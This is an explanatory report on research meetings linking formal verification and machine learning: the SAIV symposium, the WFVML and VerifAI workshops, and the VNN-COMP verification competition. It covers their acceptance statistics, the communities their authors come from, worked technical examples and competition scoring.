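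The category makes it easier to take part and suits machine-learning researchers better than the rest of the programme, but it offers them little reward. A doctoral student in machine learning who gives such a talk has no new publication to list and still has to pay for a trip to a logic conference. In 2024 the trip also clashed with ICML, which met in Vienna the same week. The published figures leave the category out, so it is hard to tell how many people used it. Giacobbe and Lukina's total for 2025 covers only original contributions, extended abstracts and case studies.

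### Submissions and acceptances

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 22–23 July | 21–22 July | 24–25 July |
| Place | Montreal | Zagreb | Lisbon |
| Held with | CAV | CAV | FLoC, including CAV |
| Organisers' number | 7th | 8th | 9th |
| Springer's number | First | Second | Third |
| Submissions | unknown | 28 | 34 |
| Papers in the proceedings, without competition papers | 9 | 13 | 17 |
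| Breakdown by type | unknown | 8 regular papers, 4 extended abstracts, 1 case study | 17 "full papers" |
| Competition papers | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Posters | unknown | over 20 | unknown |

The SAIV committee accepted 13 of 28 submissions (46%) in 2025. Three members reviewed each paper, and they knew who had written it. In 2022, FoMLAS assigned at least two reviewers to each paper and accepted all 17 submissions. SAIV is much more selective than this predecessor, and it also formally publishes more papers than FoMLAS, which published eight in 2022 and six in 2023. The new category for benchmarks and case studies contributed only one paper to the volume in its first year.

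The 2026 figures come from the publisher's description of the book, *AI Verification*, as reproduced by the German bookseller Schweitzer Online. It says the 17 full papers and four competition papers were "selected from 34 submissions", but it is unclear whether the 34 include competition papers. If they don't, the acceptance rate for full papers was 50%. If they do, at most 30 of the submissions were full papers, and the rate was about 57% or higher. Either way, there is no sign that SAIV became more selective as it grew.

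The four competition papers each year are short accounts of tools or benchmarks, for which VNN-COMP offers four to six pages in SAIV's proceedings. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 told teams that they could take part remotely without attending SAIV.

A selective meeting with a Springer volume benefits formal-methods researchers more than machine-learning researchers, for whom an LNCS paper at a young symposium is less valuable than one at NeurIPS. In this respect the merger moved the meeting towards the customs of formal methods, and the presentation-only category had to give machine-learning researchers a reason to attend.

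### Who reviews and writes for SAIV

The next table groups chairs, reviewers, authors and invited speakers by the research community they come from. As with FoMLAS, the grouping is based on affiliations and best-known earlier work, so individual placements are open to dispute.

| Group | People | Formal methods | Machine learning | Both | Other or unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs, 2024 to 2026 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
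| Programme committee 2024, without chairs | 30 | 23 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Authors in the 2024 proceedings | 35 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Invited speakers 2025 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Invited speakers 2026, as announced | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Seven people have chaired the three editions, and all came from formal methods. Narodytska is the least clear case, because she published much of her work on constraint solving at AI conferences. By contrast, one of the four organisers of the 2018 Dagstuhl seminar was a machine-learning researcher.

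The 2024 committee had 30 reviewers, twice as many as the 2022 FoMLAS committee, the last with a known breakdown. Thirteen of the 15 reviewers from 2022 returned, along with 17 others. Three of the 17 came from machine learning, a field with no reviewers on the 2022 committee: Linyi Li, who wrote the survey of certified robustness discussed earlier; Kaidi Xu, who worked on bound propagation and helped organise SRML; and Abhinav Verma, who works on reinforcement learning with readable programs. Three reviewers out of 30 can ensure that someone on the committee understands a bound-propagation paper, but they can do little to recruit authors from their own field.

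The nine papers in the 2024 volume have 35 authors, about four of whom came from machine learning: Jia Yuan Yu, Anirban Roy, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn. Hoos has also worked on satisfiability and could count as "both". At FoMLAS in 2022, one of 29 authors came from machine learning. Many of the 13 authors in the last column are students with few earlier papers, and sorting them differently could raise or lower the machine-learning share considerably.

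A larger share of the papers also came from outside the committee. Five of the nine had no author among the chairs or reviewers, even though the committee had grown, compared with only two of 17 talks at FoMLAS in 2022. The counts aren't fully comparable, because the 2022 one includes talks that were never published, but the gap is large. SAIV's open call attracted people whom the FoMLAS call had not. Location may have helped in one case, since Yu works at Concordia University in Montreal and his group could attend without travelling.

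### Invited speakers

In 2025 Giacobbe and Lukina invited six speakers to Zagreb. Andreea Costea, Guillermo Pérez and Masaki Waga came from formal methods or programming languages. Eleonora Giunchiglia of Imperial College London, who trains networks to respect logical constraints, was the one machine-learning researcher. Luca Arnaboldi works mainly on security. Arnaboldi and Costea came from the chairs' universities, Birmingham and Delft.

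The sixth speaker, Nora Ammann, represented the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, including a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. The preface gives neither the title nor the subject of her talk. A funder's presence could matter more to the two communities than another research talk, since a funder can require verification and machine-learning groups to apply for a grant together. There is no evidence that the Zagreb meeting led to such a grant.

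The chairs announced a keynote by Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT for the 2026 symposium in Lisbon. He is known for program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that satisfies a specification. He had attended the Dagstuhl meeting in 2018 and reviewed for FoMLAS in 2019. The four other speakers were newer to these meetings. Sara Magliacane of the University of Amsterdam studies how machines can learn causes from data, and Lenka Tětková of the Technical University of Denmark studies the internal representations of networks. Lars Lindemann works on control, and Đorđe Žikelić has published at both verification and AI conferences.

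Tětková announced a talk called "Latent space navigation", on interpretation, probing and steering. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. Probing means training a simple classifier on those lists to find out what information they contain, and steering means changing the numbers to alter the network's behaviour. Verifiers lack a way to state properties for images and text in terms of something more meaningful than pixels, and either method could supply one, though neither proves anything about all inputs in a set.

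Two of the five speakers in 2026 came from machine learning, compared with one of six in 2025 and none in the last year of either predecessor. The numbers are small and the chairs chose each speaker individually, but the increase fits the pattern of SRML, where personal invitations had also brought in machine learning researchers.

The setting, however, favoured formal methods. FLoC drew more than 2,100 participants to ten conferences and 86 workshops, according to *FLoC 2026* (2026) by INESC-ID, the Lisbon institute that co-organised it. All ten conferences deal with logic and its applications, so visitors to SAIV from other FLoC events were far more likely to be logicians than machine-learning researchers.

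### The wider scope

SAIV's chairs divided its scope into two parts. "Formal methods for AI" covers the traditional subject of FoMLAS, and "AI for formal methods" covers machine learning as an aid to proving theorems, writing programs or designing controllers. By 2025 the topics also included differentiable proof certificates, where a researcher trains a network to serve as the evidence for a proof and a verifier then checks that evidence.

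The second half could attract machine-learning researchers with no interest in robustness, or give formal-methods researchers a new place to publish papers that use machine learning. As a first indication, two of the nine papers in the 2024 volume belong to the second half: *Chronosymbolic Learning* by Ziyan Luo and Xujie Si, and *Clover* by Chuyue Sun, Ying Sheng, Oded Padon and Clark Barrett.

Luo and Si work on a standard problem in program verification. To prove that a loop never reaches a bad state, a verifier needs an invariant, a statement that holds when the loop starts, stays true after every pass and rules out the bad state. Take a program (a toy example, not theirs) that starts with $x = 0$ and $y = 0$ and on every pass adds 1 to $x$ and 2 to $y$. Can $y$ ever be 7? The verifier has to find a statement $I$ about whole numbers $x$ and $y$ that satisfies three conditions:

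$$
\begin{aligned}
x = 0 \wedge y = 0 &\;\Rightarrow\; I(x, y)\\
I(x, y) &\;\Rightarrow\; I(x+1,\, y+2)\\
I(x, y) &\;\Rightarrow\; y \neq 7
\end{aligned}
$$

Conditions of this form are called constrained Horn clauses. A learning program can guess a relation between $x$ and $y$ from a few pairs that the loop reaches, such as (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4). If it guesses $y \le 2x$, an SMT solver confirms the first two conditions but finds that the third fails, because the guess allows $x = 4$ and $y = 7$. The learner receives that pair as one to exclude and tries $y = 2x$, which satisfies all three. Luo and Si combine such a learner with a symbolic reasoner that works out some of the reachable and bad states exactly, so the learner has less to guess. A wrong guess wastes time but never produces a false proof, because the solver checks every guess.

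*Clover* applies a similar division of labour to code written by language models. The model produces a program, a formal specification and a plain-language description, and the system accepts the program only if all three agree. A verifier checks the program against the specification. For the pairs that include the description, the system prompts the model to rebuild one item from the other and tests whether the result matches the original.

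Of the six people who wrote these two papers, Barrett and Padon come from formal methods, Si and Sheng have published in both fields, and Luo and Sun were students. None of them was an established researcher from machine learning alone. This suggests that the wider scope mainly served formal-methods researchers who use machine learning, along with a few people who already worked in both fields. But two papers are little evidence, and the balance may have shifted in later editions because language models have become far better at writing code and proofs since 2024.

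The 2024 papers by machine-learning researchers fell under the other half of the symposium's scope. Annelot Bosman, Anna Münz, Hoos and van Rijn used verification to study whether a classifier is equally robust for every class, which is a machine-learning question. Running a verifier on each image at different radii finds the largest $\epsilon$ at which local robustness still holds. Grouping those radii by class shows whether the network is more fragile on, say, one digit than on another, which an average over all images would hide. The paper needs a good verifier but does not introduce a new one. Using a verifier as a measuring instrument in this way may be the easiest way for machine-learning researchers to take part. Yu's paper, with Ningsheng Zhao, Krzysztof Dzieciolowski and Trang Bui, has less to do with proof. It analyses errors in Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction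 among the inputs.

Ravi Mangal led a paper, written with Roy and five others, that addresses a long-standing problem with images. A verifier can't check a rule about trucks or wheels unless somebody defines those words in terms of pixels. The team takes the definitions from a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures with captions. They build a map between its internal representations and the classifier's, so that a word such as "wheels" corresponds to a direction in the classifier's representations. A user can then state and check a rule like "anything classed as a truck resembles wheels more than ears". The check is only as reliable as the map and the vision-language model's representation of the words, and neither has been proven accurate.

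By 2026 engineers from industry were contributing as well. Critical Software, the Portuguese company behind *Dependable AI*, announced a SAIV paper on how to specify the basic operations of neural networks. The company and its partners describe each operation both mathematically and at the implementation level, then prove that the second description matches the first. For ReLU, the mathematical description might state that each output is $\max(x, 0)$, while the other might describe a loop over an array in memory. The guarantee then also applies to code, in C for instance, extracted from the implementation-level description. The partners include Airbus and Thales, and the aim is certification for aircraft and other safety-critical products, a demand from outside the two research communities.

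## Workshops at machine-learning conferences

Most of the joint meetings took place at formal-methods conferences, and few machine-learning researchers attended. WFVML met at ICML in 2022 and 2023, so formal-methods researchers had to travel to a machine-learning conference instead. Its organisers could reach far more machine-learning researchers than the FoMLAS organisers could, but WFVML was less certain than FoMLAS to be held again each year.

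### How organisers win a place

NeurIPS selects its workshops anew each year. *NeurIPS 2024 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (Han, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) set an application period of 22 April to 7 June and a decision deadline of 12 July, five months before the workshops. NeurIPS asked for seven to nine hours of sessions, some form of community building, and a topic relevant to "an appreciable fraction of the NeurIPS community". It gave each workshop some free registrations but did not pay for anyone's travel.

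Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* that they had received 204 proposals and accepted 56, or 27%. They recruited 189 reviewers, enough to give almost every proposal at least two reviews, and asked them to consider scientific merit and broader impact. In addition to the reviews, the chairs considered the balance between research areas, between theory and applications, and between mainstream and emerging topics, and they had more strong proposals about large language models than they could accept. A policy like this could help verification, because it is a small subject with few competing proposals, or hurt it, because few people at NeurIPS work on it.

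ICML also appears to select workshops from written proposals, since the abstract of its *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning* still contains the words "we propose".

CAV also requires a proposal. For the 2024 workshops, proposals were due by 1 December 2023, and CAV promised an answer by 18 December, after the workshop chair, the programme chairs and members of the steering committee had reviewed them. The rules at CAV and NeurIPS therefore differ less than the workshops' histories. FoMLAS met with CAV every summer from 2019 to 2023, and SAIV has done so since, while the only known editions of WFVML are those of 2022 and 2023.

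### WFVML in Baltimore, 2022

Nine people organised the first WFVML, held on 22 July 2022. Huan Zhang, Leslie Rice, Kaidi Xu, Aditi Raghunathan, Wan-Yi Lin, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Zico Kolter came from machine learning, Clark Barrett from formal methods, and Martin Vechev from the Zurich group, which counts as part of both fields. Zhang and Xu had worked on SRML, the online workshop at ATVA, the previous autumn. The organisers wrote in their ICML abstract that they aimed to make machine-learning researchers more aware of formal verification and to bring together people from many disciplines.

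The programme on ICML's website listed six half-hour invited talks, six 15-minute contributed talks, two poster sessions and a 45-minute panel. None of the invited speakers came from formal methods alone. M. Pawan Kumar came from machine learning, and Gagandeep Singh can be counted in both fields. The other four came from neighbouring fields: Suman Jana from security, Somayeh Sojoudi from optimisation and control, Changliu Liu from robotics, and Anton Dahbura, of Johns Hopkins University in the host city of Baltimore, from dependable and secure systems.

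Singh spoke about sharing proofs, so that a verifier need not start again for every image. To reuse earlier work, cut the network into an early part $h$ and a late part $g$, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. Suppose the tool has already proved that $g$ maps every point of some region $T$ to an acceptable output. For a new set of inputs $\phi'$, it then only has to show that the early part lands inside $T$:

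$$h(\phi') \subseteq T \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(\phi') \subseteq g(T) \subseteq \psi .$$

If the new image resembles an old one, the check may succeed, and the tool can skip the rest of the network. If the check fails, the tool continues as usual after a small delay.

Kumar discussed using neural networks to verify other neural networks. For example, a trained network can predict which ReLU a branch-and-bound tool should split next. As with the learned loop invariants at SAIV, a bad prediction slows verification but can't produce a false proof.

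Three of the six contributed talks had an invited speaker (Kumar, Liu or Sojoudi) among their authors, so the talks were less open than the poster sessions. WFVML also competed with ICML workshops held the same day on adversarial machine learning, cybersecurity and safe learning for self-driving cars, which might have interested the people it hoped to reach.

### WFVML in Honolulu, 2023

The second edition was held on 28 July 2023. ICML's *Workshops* (2023) lists ten organisers. Rice, Zhang, Hsieh and Kolter returned, and Zhouxing Shi, from machine learning, joined them. The others were Vechev and his student Mark Müller, Sojoudi and her student Brendon Anderson, and Shubham Ugare, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois. Barrett had left, and no other established formal-methods researcher replaced him.

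The organisers announced eight invited speakers for 2023. At least two of those who spoke, Aws Albarghouthi and Armando Solar-Lezama, came from programming languages, which this report counts as part of formal methods. The 2022 list had included no one from formal methods.

Albarghouthi and Zhang (2023), in *Certifying Robustness*, described guarantees against attacks on the training data and on the inputs at the same time. An attacker who poisons training data slips in examples that teach the network something false. One ingredient of their approach was ensembling, which means combining many networks, and its simplest version shows how a guarantee is possible without looking inside any of them. Divide the training data into separate parts, train one network on each part and let the networks vote. An added example ends up in one part and can change only one vote. If the leading class has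 $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, then $r$ added examples cannot change the answer as long as

$$r < \frac{n_A - n_B}{2}.$$

In a hypothetical vote of 35 to 15 among 50 networks, nine poisoned examples cannot change the result, but ten could produce a tie. At the 2022 workshop, Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi presented an improved defence based on aggregation. The drawback is that each network is trained on only a fraction of the data and is usually less accurate.

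Coogan's *Contraction-guided safety and reachability analysis of neural network controlled systems* describes how to compute a box that contains every state a machine controlled by a neural network could reach. Coogan builds a larger system that tracks the box's upper and lower edges together, so one run of it covers all runs of the original. This requires bounds on the controller's output, which he gets by querying a network verifier as rarely as possible.

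A small example (not his) shows why the type of bound matters. A vehicle is at position $x$ between 1 and 2, and the network tells it to move by $u = -x/2$. A verifier that returns only an interval reports that $u$ lies between $-1$ and $-0.5$, so the edges of the next box are

$$1 - 1 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 - 0.5 = 1.5 .$$

If the verifier returns linear bounds instead, the bounds can preserve the relation between $u$ and $x$. The next position is then $x - x/2 = x/2$, which lies between 0.5 and 1. This second box is a third as wide as the first, and the difference grows with every step because each box is the starting point for the next. Coogan's method accepts both types of bound, so people working in control can use verifiers built by the other two communities without knowing how the verifiers work.

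Solar-Lezama (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Learning as a Path to Learning with Guarantees*, proposed changing the kind of model people train. His group combines neural components with program structure, which he argued could give learned systems stronger safety guarantees. Singh (2023) returned with *Trust and Safety with Certified AI*, a talk on applications in vision, finance and other areas. He also wanted to make certified AI usable by developers "lacking formal backgrounds", which is close to the 2022 organisers' first aim.

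### What the papers were about

Authors presented 23 papers in 2022 and 23 in 2023, when ICML split them between a *Morning Poster Session* and an *Afternoon Poster Session*. The next table sorts them by subject, mostly from their titles, so a few could belong under a different subject. It probably undercounts papers on randomized smoothing, which authors don't always mention in a title.

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 |
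|---|---|---|
| Verifiers and benchmarks | 9 | 8 |
| Certified training and networks designed for verification | 4 | 3 |
| Smoothing | 2 | 1 |
| Control and reinforcement learning | 4 | 4 |
| Other | 4 | 7 |

Some work on verifiers extended familiar methods to new kinds of networks. Shi and five co-authors, three of them fellow organisers, presented branch and bound for networks with general nonlinearities. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so splitting it at zero removes the approximation error. A smooth curve has no such point, so splitting it only narrows the range in which the tool has to approximate, and choosing where to split is harder.

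Luca Marzari and colleagues at the University of Verona asked how many inputs violate a property. For the small network $y = |x|$ on $[-1, 1]$ and the false property $y \le 0.9$, an ordinary verifier would return one counterexample and stop. Counting would show that 10% of the range is unsafe. A developer would want to know whether 10% of inputs are unsafe or only one in a billion.

In certified training, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues used interval bounds during training and branch and bound afterwards. Interval bounds are fast enough to compute at every training step, while branch and bound is slower but only has to run once, for the final proof. Müller, Vechev and two colleagues had two papers in 2023, one on why training with interval bounds works and one on its connection with adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs.

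The two smoothing papers of 2022 both concerned the mathematics behind the certificate. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a winning class of probability at least $p > 1/2$, the usual guarantee covers every change of Euclidean length less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is about 0.64. Anderson, Samuel Pfrommer and Sojoudi worked on how to choose the smoothing optimally. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein addressed floating-point arithmetic. The formula assumes real numbers, while a computer rounds, and a theorem about real numbers need not hold for the program that runs. People who verify software have worried about such gaps for a long time, but here two machine-learning researchers raised the issue.

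Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied an early prototype of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, which uses neural networks as a compressed replacement for a large table of advice. The usual benchmark properties concern one piece of advice at a time. Bak and Tran instead analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion, working backwards from unsafe states to find which earlier states could lead to them. They concluded that the compressed version was unsafe.

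From 2022 to 2023, the papers in the last row of the table increased in number and had less to do with verification. In 2022 they covered data poisoning, attacks on language classifiers, privacy and explanations. By 2023 they included molecular modelling, feature selection and how language models represent the meaning of programs. Tessa Han and colleagues at Harvard estimated local robustness instead of proving it. The call for papers had evidently reached people outside the field, which was one of the organisers' aims, but it is doubtful that a paper on feature selection has much to do with verification.

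### Which community the authors came from

The following table places each paper in the home community of its established authors, judged, as in the earlier counts, by their affiliations and best-known work. "Both or mixed" covers papers by groups that already belong to both communities and papers with established authors from each.

| Papers | Formal methods | Machine learning | Both or mixed | Other |
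|---|---|---|---|---|
| WFVML 2022 (23) | 7 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| WFVML 2023 (23) | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The 2022 row shows the most even mixture of the two fields at any of the paper workshops so far. Alessio Lomuscio, Taylor Johnson, Bak and Tran all had papers in Baltimore, and several people were active at both WFVML and FoMLAS that summer. At FoMLAS in Haifa nine days later, only one of the 29 authors in the volume clearly came from machine learning. The WFVML count is of papers and the FoMLAS count is of people, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference. Formal-methods researchers were more willing to present at ICML than machine-learning researchers were to present at CAV.

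Formal-methods researchers who verify neural networks need machine-learning researchers to use their tools, and a poster at ICML reaches a much bigger audience than a talk at a CAV workshop. Machine-learning researchers who train robust networks don't need an audience at CAV.

The mixture did not last into 2023, when none of the formal-methods authors from 2022 had a paper at the workshop and the three papers in that column came from new people. FoMLAS and WFVML were about as far apart in time in 2023 as in 2022, so the calendar is a poor explanation. Travel may be a better one, because anyone attending both had to get from Paris to Honolulu. Barrett's departure from the organising team could also have mattered. He was an author of the one mixed paper in 2022, on distribution shifts, and he knew most of the formal-methods researchers who might have submitted.

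Little of the increase in the "both or mixed" column is progress, because four of the five papers came from the Zurich and Illinois groups, which had published in both fields before WFVML existed. Each group also had a member among the organisers. Anton Xue wrote the fifth paper, on guarantees for explanations of a classifier's decisions, with Rajeev Alur, a formal-methods researcher, and Eric Wong, a machine-learning researcher. All three worked at the University of Pennsylvania.

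### The proposal for NeurIPS 2024

In 2024 a group proposed a third edition for NeurIPS in Vancouver, on 14 or 15 December. They changed the title from "Formal Verification *of* Machine Learning" to "Formal Verification *and* Machine Learning" and widened the scope to match. According to a copy of their website, WFVML (2024), the workshop would also cover using machine learning to help verify ordinary software, and formal verification for generative AI. SAIV's chairs had widened their scope similarly that spring.

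The proposers also explained that the workshop was needed because "different target audiences and, thus, conferences of choice have limited their interaction so far". Here "their" refers to people who verify machine-learning systems and people who use machine learning to verify software, though the sentence can easily be read as a remark about formal methods and machine learning in general. The proposers did not mention a wider gap between the formal verification and machine-learning communities until the next paragraph.

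The workshop's own history gives the remark some support as an explanation of the wider gap. Formal-methods researchers came when they had a suitable venue at ICML in 2022, but a venue was not enough to bring the same people back in 2023. Urban, who complained of "minimal dialogue" that same autumn, put more weight on appeal and suggested looking for ways to make formal methods more attractive to machine-learning researchers. The two explanations lead to different remedies, since a shared venue helps only if people want to hear from the other side.

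The workshop is not on Salim and colleagues' preliminary list of accepted workshops. The reason is unknown; the chairs may have rejected the proposal, or the proposers may have withdrawn it or never submitted it. The proposers did plan around NeurIPS's timetable, setting the paper deadline one day before the date the chairs suggested and notifications on the last permitted day.

A related workshop, New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, did better. It is mainly about attacks and defences. It met at ICML on the same day as WFVML in 2022, returned in 2023, and is on the NeurIPS list for 2024. In 2023 its organisers added large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, to the programme. Interest was concentrated on such models, and about a third of the 56 workshops accepted for NeurIPS 2024 have generative AI, language models or other large models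 in their titles. Most verifiers of that period worked on networks many thousands of times smaller.

No workshop on the 2024 list is devoted to neural network verification, but NeurIPS may have held one in another year. TSRML's *Related Workshops*, compiled for a 2022 workshop on trustworthy machine learning, gives slight evidence that it didn't between 2019 and 2022. WFVML is the only meeting listed there for those years that is named after formal verification, but the list doesn't cover NeurIPS systematically.

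### VerifAI and the turn to generative AI

Verification returned to a large machine-learning conference in a different form when VerifAI (2025), in full "AI Verification in the Wild", met at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Singapore on 27 April 2025. The organisers wanted to combine generative AI with established formal tools such as satisfiability solvers and theorem provers, which check mathematical proofs step by step. These tools are reliable but harder to scale than language models, which can be wrong.

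In spite of its name, VerifAI is mostly not about neural network verification. In its typical setting, a language model $f$ receives one request $x$ and produces an answer $f(x)$, and a separate checker $V$ examines that answer:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{verifying a network:} &\quad f(x) \in \psi \ \text{ for all } x \in \phi\\
\text{checking an answer:} &\quad V(x, f(x)) = \text{accept} \ \text{ for the request } x
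\end{aligned}
$$

If a language model writes a program that sorts lists, a proof tool may be able to show that the program sorts every possible list correctly. The proof covers only that program, so it doesn't rule out the model writing a faulty one in response to the next request.

Checking answers has a practical advantage, because the checker never has to analyse the model's billions of weights. It also allows repeated attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of writing a correct program and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

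$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89 ,$$

and a sound checker will throw out the failures. This is no help where the output takes effect immediately. A network that steers an aircraft cannot make ten attempts, and a checker that rejects its advice still has to put something in its place.

The checker also needs a correct specification. In their call for papers, VerifAI's organisers asked how to ensure that AI-generated test conditions match the properties people want. They also invited work on "AI as verifiers", where a probabilistic method judges an answer and gives what they called soft assurances. Most formal-methods researchers would not regard that as verification, since the judge may be wrong in the same way as the model it is judging.

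VerifAI's submission rules followed the customs of machine-learning workshops. Papers were non-archival, reviewers did not know who had written them, and authors could submit work already published or under review elsewhere. The workshop also had a two-page track for small findings and a special theme on code generation.

Seven of the 27 contributions listed by ICLR's *VerifAI* had an author who had earlier organised or written for WFVML. These authors included Singh, Vechev, Stephan Günnemann and Marco Huber. Christopher Brix, who had presented the VNN-COMP results at FoMLAS, also contributed. So the workshop still had some room for researchers who had started with network verification, though their contributions may have been on other topics.

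The second edition took place at ICLR on 26 April 2026. ICLR's *VerifAI-2* (2026) lists six organisers, including Solar-Lezama, a senior researcher from the formal-methods side who was an invited speaker at WFVML in 2023. Contributions rose to 33, but only four had an author who had organised or written for WFVML, and all four involved current or former members of the Illinois group.

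## The annual verification competition

Entering VNN-COMP takes more work than giving a workshop talk. A team has to make its tool read the shared network and property files, run it on networks that other groups trained, and let the organisers score the answers. All the tools are scored in the same way on the same problems, whereas speakers at SAIV can use different definitions of success. The competition should therefore be the joint activity most likely to lead machine-learning and formal-methods researchers to use each other's work.

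Bringing researchers together was one of the organisers' four goals, according to Brix and colleagues' review of the competition's first three years. The others were defining standards, comparing tools fairly and drawing attention to problems worth solving.

### From registration to report

The steps below follow the 2026 contest as Ladner and colleagues describe it. Exact dates for the early steps come from VNN-COMP's 2025 website.

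1. In February the organisers call for participants. In 2025 teams had until 24 March to register, though they could still join later.
2. Organisers and participants discuss the rules from March and settle them in May. They use a public thread on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and in 2025 they also held a video meeting on 3 April.
3. From April to June, people propose benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Proposers don't need to enter a tool. The time limits in one benchmark may add up to six hours, so a benchmark on classifying sentences has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each.
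4. In June each tool team votes on the benchmarks. Those that at least half of the teams support enter the regular track, which decides the ranking. A benchmark with fewer votes, but at least one, goes into an extended track with its own scores.
5. In mid-July the teams submit their tools, with scripts that install and run them. In 2025 they did this through an account on VNN-COMP's submission site. They fix their tools' settings before they see the final test instances.
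6. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three types that cost about the same, one with 64 virtual processors and two with fewer processors and a graphics card. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on the machine with the larger graphics card.
7. The organisers present the results at SAIV, which in 2026 they did on 24 July.
8. They then write a report, in which teams and benchmark proposers describe their own contributions. The 2025 report came out in December, five months after the results.

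The 2026 benchmarks contained 3,618 instances with time limits totalling 147.5 hours. Two benchmarks went well over the six-hour cap. In 2022 the main machine types cost about three dollars an hour. At that price, a tool that used every time limit in full would cost about $440 to run. Sponsors, which in 2026 were SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, pay for this. To save money, the organisers have published the evaluation software so teams can test their tools on their own servers first.

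### How tools score

A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample, and loses 150 for each wrong one. It gets nothing for crashing, running out of time or answering "unknown". If tool $T$ gives $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers on benchmark $b$, its points are

$$p_{T,b} = 10c - 150w .$$

The organisers then divide by the best result on that benchmark and add up the benchmarks:

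$$\text{score}(T) = \sum_b 100\cdot\frac{p_{T,b}}{\max_{T'} p_{T',b}} .$$

Here is an invented contest with three tools and two benchmarks, the first with 100 instances and the second with 10.

| Tool | First benchmark | Points | Score | Second benchmark | Points | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 correct | 800 | 100 | 4 correct | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| Q | 90 correct, 1 wrong | 750 | 93.75 | 5 correct | 50 | 62.5 | 156.25 |
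| R | 50 correct | 500 | 62.5 | 8 correct | 80 | 100 | 162.5 |

R wins with 58 correct answers, compared with 84 for P and 95 for Q, because the small benchmark counts as much as the large one. Q would have beaten R by 162.5 to about 155.6 if it had returned "unknown" on the instance it got wrong. Claiming an uncertain result raises a tool's expected score only if the chance of being right is above 150/160, or about 94%.

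For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output, but they don't check proofs. If one tool reports that a property holds and another reports that it doesn't, the second must produce a valid counterexample or its answer counts as wrong.

### Results since 2020

The organisers introduced regular and extended tracks in 2024, and starting that year, the next table gives the two sets of benchmarks separately. Figures for earlier years leave out unscored benchmarks.

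| Year | Host | Teams | Benchmarks | Winner | Winning team's institutions | Winning team's home community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | VNN20 | 8 | 5 | None declared | – | – |
| 2021 | FoMLAS | 12 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia, UCLA | Machine learning, security |
| 2022 | FoMLAS | 11 | 12 | α,β-CROWN | Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia, UCLA | Machine learning, security |
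| 2023 | FoMLAS | 7 | 10 | α,β-CROWN | unknown | Machine learning |
| 2024 | SAIV | 8 | 12 + 8 | α,β-CROWN | Illinois, UCLA, Drexel, Duke, RWTH Aachen | Machine learning |
| 2025 | SAIV | 7 | 16 + 9 | α,β-CROWN | Illinois, UCLA, Drexel, Duke, RWTH Aachen | Machine learning |
| 2026 | SAIV | 11, with 13 tools | 24 + 6 | α,β-CROWN | Illinois, UCLA, Drexel, Duke, RWTH Aachen | Machine learning |

The 2020 contest was a trial run. Teams used their own computers, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so nobody could compare the results. The organisers moved to rented machines and common file formats in 2021. That year they settled disagreements between tools by majority vote, a poor method for mathematical questions, and the choice of voting scheme affected who came third. In 2022 they required a counterexample instead and automated the runs. They later raised the penalty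 for a wrong answer from 100 points to 150 and dropped a bonus for speed.

α,β-CROWN's lead has shrunk. In 2024 it had the best result on all 12 regular benchmarks, and the runner-up, PyRAT, reached 83% of its score, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. NeuralSAT reached 91% in 2025, and a newcomer called Vibecheck reached 97% in 2026.

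Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. In 2022, teams registered 18 tools but only 11 reached the contest, and Brix and colleagues suspected that the effort of supporting the formats and the many kinds of benchmark put teams off. Vibecheck's success suggests that a small group with a coding agent may now manage that work in a summer, which could change who takes part. Bak had years of experience with verification tools, though, so his result doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same.

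### Who enters the contest

Both communities submit tools, but few come from machine learning. On a rough count by the developers' home community, two of the 12 tools ranked in 2021 came from machine learning, α,β-CROWN and Oxford's OVAL. A third, ERAN, came from the Zurich and Illinois groups that belong to both fields. In 2024 and 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only machine-learning entry. In 2026 it was again the only one, among 13 tools, unless SuperSimple counts, a deliberately basic tool by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen, who works on certified training. Most of the other tools came from formal methods, including software engineering, so the contest has become one in which a machine-learning team beats mostly formal-methods teams.

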